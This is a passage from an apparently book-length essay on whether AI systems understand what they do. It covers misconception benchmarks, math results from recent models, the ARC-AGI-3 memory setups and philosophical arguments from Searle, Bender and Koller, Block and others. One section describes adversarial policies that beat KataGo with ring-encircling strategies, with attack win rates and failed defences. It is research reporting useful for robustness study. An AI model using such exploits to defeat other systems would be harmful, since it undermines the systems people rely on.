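In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described another human failing, the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes their work, people feel that they know how bicycles and zippers work until they have to explain them in detail, and then their confidence collapses. This failing is less relevant than it may seem, because the models in the benchmark gave good explanations and failed afterwards.

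Defenders of the framework can answer the physics example by adding questions. A student who thinks heavier things push harder will probably make the same mistake about a truck and a car as about two people pushing off each other on wheeled chairs. The test works because its wrong options are based on such beliefs. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will calculate 52 − 38 = 26 and 71 − 45 = 34, so a teacher who has seen one answer can predict the next.

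*MalruleLib* (2026) turns mathematical misconceptions of this kind into programs and tests whether language models can predict a student's next wrong answer. The models solved 65.7% of the problems correctly, but when the new problem had a different form, they predicted only 40.5% of the wrong answers, or 46.5% if they also saw the student's steps. The gap is partly because training rewards correct answers. It also suggests that following a wrong rule consistently, as the child does, is a separate skill that models have had little chance to learn.

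Human misconceptions are not perfectly stable, though. Andrea diSessa (1993) argued that everyday ideas about physics are a loose collection of small pieces, and that which ones a person uses depends on the situation. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller (1995) found that students' answers to Force Concept Inventory questions about the same concept were only loosely related. The difference in regularity between human and model errors is therefore probably one of degree. GPT-4o's choice of "soft" is still hard to explain as a misconception, since no mistaken belief about rhyme schemes would produce both that choice and the correct answer that followed.

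### Evidence from later models

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. No one appears to have published a replication of the benchmark with newer models or with people. Some later studies have looked for similar gaps using other tasks.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested reasoning models on grid puzzles that each involve one of 16 concepts, such as "above and below". Models had to work out each puzzle's rule and apply it to ten new grids. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, so in about 70% of them it solved some grids and failed others. The paper concludes that models often apply a rule inconsistently. But a model could also produce this pattern by consistently applying an incomplete rule that works for only some of the grids.

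*BrainBench* (2026) found that models can fail to use a fact they know when a more common pattern points to a different answer. For example, models may recommend walking to a nearby car wash because walking usually makes sense for short distances. They can state that a car has to be present to be washed, but their average accuracy on questions with such unstated physical constraints was only 40%.

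Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, show a similar gap. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of crisps that have gone mouldy. A model may correctly answer that she doesn't know about the mould, but then predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measured this gap on SimpleToM, a set of such stories. Depending on the model, accuracy was 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on questions about behaviour and whether it was reasonable than on direct questions about what people knew. Riemer et al. (2025), in *Position*, likewise found that models that predict other agents well may still adapt poorly to them, even when those agents follow very simple strategies.

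Researchers closed part of the gap on these stories by adding help to the prompt or training the model further. When a prompt was enough, the model already had much of what it needed to answer correctly but hadn't used it. Similarly, a student who can recite Newton's third law may get the truck question right after a reminder that the law applies to collisions.

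## Abilities above human level beside elementary failures

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so when an expert makes a basic mistake, the usual cause is haste or tiredness. Language models and game programs are much less consistent across tasks. The same system can solve problems that specialists cannot solve and fail at something most people find easy, partly because it has different resources from a person.

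A person who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 660 million words in 60 years. Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, reading them would take about 17,000 such lifetimes. As the digit test showed, a model can also hold far more in its context than a person can hold in short-term memory.

Models can also make many attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

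1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Making many attempts only helps if something can pick out the successful one, such as a program that checks proofs or the score in a game. Developers need the same kind of check to train reasoning models on their own attempts. We should therefore expect models to be furthest ahead in mathematics, programming and games.

On the other hand, models need far more examples than people do. The chess program AlphaZero learned from tens of millions of games against itself, whereas someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. Models also learn little after training because their parameters stay fixed during use. A person who loses to a trick will probably watch out for it next time, but a model can do so only if its input contains a record of the loss.

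### How amateurs can beat the strongest Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it.

KataGo, the strongest Go program with public parameters, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. With 4,096 visits, roughly the number of positions the search examines before each move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

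Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first attacker exploited a technicality, getting KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. After the team blocked this with a simple rule, a new attacker learned to build a small group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

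| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search helps, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker also loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

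### Why a ring can seem safe

David Wu, who developed KataGo, has suggested how the mistake arises. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly receives information from its immediate neighbours. The network may therefore count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can return to its starting point, and the network can then count the same liberties again. After four laps, it would count 12 liberties for a ring that has only three left, and a group with 12 liberties is in no immediate danger.

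The misjudgement tends to disappear when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the small group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations in two positions that differed by one stone, which decided whether the ring was closed. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few groups of them differed sharply in layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same activations, which ties them to the weakness but doesn't confirm that they count liberties.

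Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether the convolutional design caused this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained a Go program based on a transformer, whose attention links distant points directly. With enough search, it played at about the level of top professionals, but a retrained attacker still won 78% of games against it, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

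Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. Large rings in danger are very rare in ordinary games. If both copies of a program overrate rings, neither will try to capture one, so the mistake rarely loses a game and training doesn't correct it. Wu's account may still describe how convolutional networks in particular go wrong. The taxi models trained only on efficient routes had a similar gap in their data.

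### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. This worked well against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker could win again.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence and includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary for general readers.

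| Program under attack | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. Another attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Yet nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, which differed in size, position or the stones inside in ways that hardly matter to a human player. One attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

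A novice can learn to defend against all the ring attacks from a short explanation, since a ring is captured like any other group. The defended networks seem to have learned only about particular kinds of ring. The comparison slightly favors humans, because nobody has been able to train an attacker on a frozen copy of a human champion, and such an attacker might find odd weaknesses in people too. But the champion could work out what had happened after a loss or two and play differently.

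No one appears to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers. KataGo still evaluates ordinary positions very well, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses those evaluations to measure how groups of stones influence each other.

### Chess ideas that champions could learn

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, much as KataGo learned Go. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its activations. AlphaZero may also have concepts that people lack, but these would be harder to find because nobody knows what to look for.

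Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, developed a way to search for them. They compared AlphaZero's activations z along its preferred line of play with those along a worse line, and looked for a simple direction v for which:

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

Such a direction could be meaningless or already familiar to chess players, so the team kept a concept only if examples of it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves and if it contained information missing from human games.

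Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to some positions and were tested on new ones. The scores show how often they found AlphaZero's answer:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

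All four improved, but Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. Each player solved only a few positions, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could come from practice or chance. If the result holds up, AlphaZero had knowledge that the best human players lacked and could partly learn, even though KataGo, trained in nearly the same way, lacked something any beginner can learn.

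### Open problems in mathematics

General-purpose language models now have an equally uneven record. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

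Open problems are a better test of whether a model can go beyond its training data, because no one has published a solution to copy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on such problems from an internal version of Astra. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. This check establishes that the conclusion follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

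Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In *1st August 2026*, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

OpenAI gave more of this information with a much larger release on 6 October 2026, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is about one family for every eleven problems, but this isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

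Many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions, and the press reports give no total. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI will add more. The company accepts that some unformalized results may contain errors. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science, among the claims that mathematicians have not yet confirmed. It adds that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

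Even if many of the unchecked proofs are wrong, very few people could have produced the results that have valid Lean proofs. This is also the kind of work in which wide reading, many attempts and reliable checking help most.

### Games without instructions

Wide reading helps much less on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games in which players must discover the rules themselves. People can solve all of its environments, but the best models scored below 1% when it appeared in March 2026. By September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, had reported two very different scores for the same model.

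In the standard setup, which is the same for all developers, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra scored 99.9% in the other setup, where the software also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories with a method OpenAI designed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in this setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

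OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Much of the apparent inability to work out the rules was therefore a loss of memory between moves, which human players never had to deal with.

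The standard score is still meaningful. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and the common setup allows a fair comparison between models. The two scores measure different things, and neither is a complete measure of Astra's ability.

With the better memory, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. It considers the result a major advance but does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

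### Failures that have gone out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is no longer hard for Astra when it can keep its reasoning, although in January 2026 *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still described its puzzles as tasks that "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans". By then, reasoning models had already exceeded average human accuracy on the older ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" and drawing an extra finger in a simple portrait are also poor examples of current systems' errors.

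Other elementary failures have lasted longer. Tests published in 2026 still found models that corrected misspelled signs instead of copying them and recommended walking to the car wash. These results may not hold for models released since, but the Go weakness has remained after several direct attempts to remove it.

### Two inferences and what they assume

Successes lead people to say that a model could not do this without understanding, and failures that it could not get that wrong if it understood. Both can be written with Bayes' rule:

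odds of understanding after a result = odds before × P(result | understanding) / P(result | no understanding)

Inferring understanding from success assumes that P(success | no understanding) is close to zero, meaning that a model without understanding would rarely succeed. Inferring a lack of understanding from failure assumes that P(failure | understanding) is close to zero, meaning that a model with understanding would rarely fail for some other reason. Both assumptions need separate evidence before anyone applies them to a model, as they do with exams designed for people.

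Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who can count miscount the r's in "strawberry" 1% of the time, and people who can't count do so 80% of the time. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that a person can't count by 80. For a model that receives tokens instead of letters, the figures might be 50% and 80%, so the same wrong answer would multiply the odds by only 1.6. The standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 likewise makes failure weaker evidence that a model didn't understand, because the model can work out a rule and then lose it before the next move.

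KataGo's strength shows that success at a task doesn't prove general understanding. To beat every professional Go player, the program needed to know when a group of stones is in danger only for the groups that occur in normal games, which was not obvious before 2022. A checked proof of an open problem is stronger evidence of understanding, because it rules out both copying a known solution and accepting a plausible but invalid argument. It doesn't rule out a long search that combines known techniques until something works, although human mathematicians often work this way too.

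KataGo's defeats are good evidence that it lacks a general rule for when rings are in danger. Missing information can't explain them, because the network receives the whole board at every move. Lack of time is also a poor explanation, because the attack usually worked even at 10 million visits. The defeats don't show that KataGo understands nothing about Go, since understanding of a game can be partial, and KataGo evaluates most other groups better than any person does.

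## What counts as understanding, and whether models have it

Saying that KataGo understands part of Go assumes that understanding can come in parts. Some philosophers accept this and count a good internal model as understanding even if it has gaps. Others deny that running a program could ever amount to understanding. They disagree partly about how these systems work and partly about what the word "understanding" should mean.

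### The man who follows the rules

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against understanding in computers. He imagines himself alone in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. Searle, who can't read Chinese, looks up the shapes of the characters and passes back the ones the rules prescribe. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. In his view, a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so it doesn't understand either, because following rules about the shapes of symbols isn't enough to know what they mean.

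A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still couldn't say what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one can't report what the other understands.

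Language models offer some support for this last step. After Anthropic's team replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude, the model called a Spanish passage French but continued it in fluent Spanish. A report produced by one process in a system can therefore be a poor guide to the information another process uses. This weakens Searle's appeal to what the man would say, but it doesn't show that the rest of the system understands anything.

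Evidence about mechanisms can't refute Searle, because his argument applies to every program. The rulebook could contain the rotation method for modular addition, and the man would follow it with no more understanding than before. Searle thought that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack, and he pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. His critics reply that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether simulating understanding produces the real thing, as it does with addition, or doesn't, as with rain.

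### Words without the world

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They call the observable part of language, such as letters and sounds, its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker wants to communicate with it, usually about something outside language. A text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained on nothing else cannot learn the pairs.

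"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. It illustrates this with two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts it and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

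GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller predicted that any model trained purely on text would fail too. The same year, GPT-3, also trained only on text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. Othello-GPT later reconstructed a board from lists of moves. Form therefore carries far more information about the world behind it than the octopus story suggests.

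These results don't settle whether such a model knows what its words mean. When GPT-3.5 worked out that City 50337 was Paris, it connected one name to other names. In 1990, Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more characters. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models bypass the problem instead of solving it. People have already tied words to their experience, and the models reuse the result. They consider an answer sound only if:

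claims in the model's answer ⊆ claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources

By this standard, a guess at someone's birthday is a hallucination even if the date is right. Floridi and colleagues advise against attributing any understanding to such systems, but that advice follows only if understanding requires a direct link to the world. People know about black holes and the Roman Senate almost entirely through other people's words, although they can relate many of those words to things they have seen.

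The octopus thought experiment is also outdated for many current models, which train on photographs as well as text and practise on programs that a computer runs. Bender and Koller accepted that text combined with other data could teach some meaning, so their argument doesn't cover these systems.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which is mostly about the costs and biases of large models. It describes a language model as stitching together word sequences from its training data according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". As an account of the mechanism, this fits a model reciting a software licence, but not Claude's hidden use of "spider" to work out a number of legs, since the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Whether the claim about meaning is right depends on whether the argument about form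 is.

### A machine with every answer in a table

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that could pass any hour-long test of conversation without understanding anything. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine looks up what both sides have said so far and replies with the next line of a stored conversation. Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking behind its answers. If he is right, good answers alone can't prove that a system is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces them.

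Nobody could build this machine. Even if the tester had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, ten turns would allow 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations. Morris and colleagues' estimate implies that a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. Block's argument needs the machine to be possible only in principle, but a table this large cannot explain any real chatbot. The swap of Texas for California inside Claude also rules out that explanation, because a table of finished answers contains no intermediate step to replace.

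*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that such findings make it increasingly hard to see language models as approximations of Block's machine. This is right, but it answers only the objection that models look up stored answers. Searle's man can carry out any calculation, and Bender and Koller's octopus is brilliant at finding patterns, so neither argument depends on stored answers. A model that doesn't store answers can also still rely on shallow shortcuts.

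Block's argument also makes research on the internal workings of networks relevant, because if understanding depends on how a system produces its answers, the system's features and circuits are evidence about whether it understands. Searle would not count them as evidence, since he would see them as more rules in the book.

### Three levels of understanding

For Beckmann and Queloz, to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels and link each to a mechanism that researchers can look for:

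| Level | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Links between features, or an internal state that the model updates | Dallas and Texas, the Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | A circuit, a group of components that carries out a procedure | Modular addition by rotation |

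To count as something like a concept of a particular bridge, a feature must respond to that bridge in many forms. It must respond most strongly to that bridge, since otherwise it might represent bridges or landmarks in general. It must also affect what the model does.

Some philosophers add that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training makes this possible. Training keeps an internal state because it helps with prediction, so the state has a function, and it fails at that function when it responds to the wrong thing. If training kept a state because it helped to predict text about horses, the state's response to a cow on a dark night is a mistake. However, someone still has to find out why training kept the state, which may be as hard as finding out what the state means.

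The second level faces another objection. An expert can find jet streams in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody says the model understands jet streams. The Othello board may be present in the network only in this sense. The best reply is that changing the encoded board changes the network's moves. Beckmann and Queloz add that the network's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, roughly in the layout of the board. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't test whether the network uses the layout, and earlier work found a fainter version of it even with probes trained on random projections of the moves.

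They also see a more integrated grasp of the game in the network trained on championship games. Its predictions depend on squares all over the board, as an expert's moves do, whereas those of the network trained on random games depend mainly on the squares that make a move legal. But the championship network did badly on Vafa and colleagues' tests of its world model, while the random-game network did well. Sensitivity to distant squares can come from strategy or from irrelevant detail, so it isn't a reliable sign of understanding.

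The reversal curse is a problem for this level too. If understanding a fact means grasping the connection between two things, a model that can name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" but can't name the work when given the composer has at best half of that understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism performs a particular task, rather than assigning the whole model to one level of understanding. The mechanism can change within a single game. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, possibly because simpler shortcuts are enough when few squares are left. They also distinguish rules that a model acquired in training from the ability to find a new rule while solving a problem. The circuit for modular addition is evidence only of a rule acquired in training, while puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI are designed to test the ability to find new ones.

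### Real patterns

A rule that connects many facts also makes them shorter to describe. Daniel Dennett used this in 1991 to define a "real pattern". A pattern in some data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than a list of the data item by item:

length of the rule + length of the data given the rule < length of the full list

The full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits in total. A programmer can write the rule in nine characters, or 72 bits, as (a+b)%113, where % means "the remainder after division by". If 1% of the answers in the table are wrong, listing the position and value of those 128 exceptions takes about another 2,600 bits. The rule and its exceptions together still take only about 3% as many bits as the full table. A pattern can therefore be real even if it has exceptions, and someone who knows the pattern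 can predict new cases.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, builds a definition of understanding on this idea. A system understands some property of another system, such as which moves are legal in a game, if it meets four conditions:

- It contains a model of the other system that is good enough for the purpose.
- The model tracks the property without memorizing individual cases.
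- Stable links connect the model to what it represents, such as the convention that a certain token stands for a certain square.
- The system can use the model to work out approximately correct predictions.

A lookup table fails the second condition because it grows with every new case. To test whether a model is more than a lookup table, a researcher can change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the predictions still hold. The taxi models that failed after a few detours did badly on this test, since a detour doesn't change the map of Manhattan. Compression alone isn't enough, because a classifier that relies on elephant skin has found a compact rule, but the wrong one.

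In one of Freeborn's examples, a network with 4,481 parameters learned a doughnut-shaped surface. Its training data consisted only of many separate points in space, each paired with a number, yet the surface it learned was in one piece and had exactly one hole. The network had reproduced properties of the whole shape that no single example contained.

In another example, Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. One learned the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It captured the regular loops in the planet's path but contained no orbit. The other had to fit an ellipse, and it found a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far an orbit is from a circle) of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093. He admits that the second system's design already contained much of Kepler's insight.

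### Real but fractured

By these conditions, neural networks often understand something, but Freeborn argues that their understanding is usually "fractured". The scientific ideal is a small set of explicit principles from which many facts follow, while a network more often has a patchwork of rules, each reliable in its own area. He borrows Ioannis Votsis's word "monstrous" for a theory whose parts don't support each other. The orbit model, with its five incompatible laws of force, was monstrous in this sense. Similarly, before a network has grasped modular addition, its right answer to 5 + 7 is no reason to expect a right answer to 6 + 7. Once it has grasped it, one right answer is a reason to expect the other, because the same mechanism produces both.

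Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because a flexible network can represent many of them and training by small improvements is likely to reach one first. Once the loss is low, nothing pushes the network to reorganize. Kumar and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the disorder in their network that drew a skull.

This explains how KataGo can beat champions yet misjudge a ring of stones. The tendency isn't universal, though, since the networks that learned metro maps formed a coherent map even though a lookup table would have been quicker to learn. The hypothesis would be more useful if it predicted where the gaps lie, because almost any mixture of success and failure can be described as fractured in hindsight. It does suggest looking for gaps where fitting the training data didn't require the network to connect its rules, as with detours in Manhattan and rings in Go.

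Freeborn doesn't extend his conclusion to language models. He separates whether they understand language from whether that gives them an understanding of the world that language describes. He also thinks much human understanding is piecemeal. For example, a physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the moon.

### Another kind of understanding, or a kind of library

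Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the debate in 2023. They cited a survey of 480 language researchers, 51% of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding. People form compact concepts and ideas about causes from little experience, whereas models draw on an enormous number of statistical connections. Mitchell and Krakauer expected models to do best at tasks that need a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is scarce and causes matter.

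People and models search documents and remember digits differently, which fits the idea that they have different kinds of understanding. The predicted division of labour between them has held up less well. GPT-6 Astra did fairly well on ARC-AGI-3, even in the standard setup, although recorded knowledge is of little use in that test.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) think it is a mistake to treat large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models to cultural and social technologies such as writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. For example, the price of wheat summarizes what thousands of farmers and buyers know, without raising the question of whether the price understands wheat.

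The comparison with libraries and markets suits a model that can reproduce *Harry Potter* and repeats common web misconceptions. It fits a reasoning model that learned from its own attempts and has proved a new theorem less well. A library doesn't produce new results, although a market can arrive at a price that no single trader knew. The comparison is mostly about what models do in society, so it is compatible with an account of understanding based on what happens inside them.

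### Giving an ability a fair chance

All of these positions use successes and failures as evidence, so they need a way to decide what a result shows. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the wording confuses her. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. An error shows that an ability is missing only if the test allowed a fair chance to use it.

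Tests can also underestimate what people understand. Speech-recognition programs recognize some distorted recordings as commands, but the same recordings sound like noise to people, who can't write down what they hear. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) used more sensitive tests. Listeners could often tell these recordings from similar noise, complete a familiar phrase that began in one, and solve simple sums. The apparent gap between people and machines came partly from asking people for a transcript.

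The format of the prompt, tokenization and limits on answer length can all hide a language model's ability. People and models are also often tested under unequal conditions. Earlier studies had found people better than models at sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen (2024) gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias called "anthropofabulation", judging a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. The potemkin test was open to this bias because it had no human comparison group.

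The distinction separates failures that look alike. GPT-4o had the information that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out" but didn't use it when completing the poem. In the reversal experiments, the model's probabilities were a much more sensitive test than its answers, but even they showed no trace of the correct name, so the way the model had to respond doesn't explain that failure.

Taken too far, this reasoning excuses every failure. Help with a test must not supply the missing ability. Reminding a model that a car has to be present to be washed practically answers the question about walking to the car wash. One check is to give the same help to a system known to lack the ability. If that system also passes, the help is enough to pass the test without the ability. Similarly, if a probe can learn random labels, its accuracy provides little evidence about the network it reads.

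Success can also mislead us about whether a model understands. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) contrasts a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety with one who passes by cheating. It argues that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost only to discount their successes. Researchers do have some reason to be suspicious of those successes. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that classified skin cancers well from photographs, partly by detecting whether the picture included a ruler, which was less likely in photographs of harmless growths.

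*Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, which says that a model has an ability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and the success is no coincidence. The cancer program doesn't meet this definition if it stops working once someone crops out the rulers. The definition is hard to apply to language models because it is often unclear what they are trying to do.

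### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

Some questions about models are factual, such as whether a model retrieves a stored answer, whether it uses an internal board, and how far its rules extend. Experiments have answered some of these for particular models and tasks, but two people can accept all the answers and still disagree about whether a model understands. For example, both may agree that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a last digit. One calls this a partial understanding of addition, while the other reserves the word "understanding" for someone who could state the rule and knows why it works. Further experiments on Claude's arithmetic wouldn't settle their disagreement.

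Other disputes are about what counts as part of the system. Freeborn includes the step that turns text into tokens, because it is a fixed part of how the system works. For him, a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" has a gap in its understanding of spelling. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists tokens among the conditions that can hide an ability, so the same error would be much weaker evidence of such a gap. The two agree on what happens inside the computer. The same choice arises in Searle's room, where the candidate for understanding is either the man or the whole room, and in ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depends on whether the software that retains its reasoning counts as part of the player.

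The argument about grounding is partly about facts and partly about definitions. Systems can learn more from text alone than Bender and Koller expected. Whether a network of connections between words counts as meaning, if nothing ties it directly to the world, depends on how we define meaning.

Choosing a definition of understanding can't settle Searle's objection. If understanding a sentence involves consciously experiencing its meaning, a machine either has that experience or doesn't, whatever we call it. None of the probes, interventions or exams described so far measures whether it does. The workspace experiments on Claude come closest, but they tested which information the model could report and reuse.
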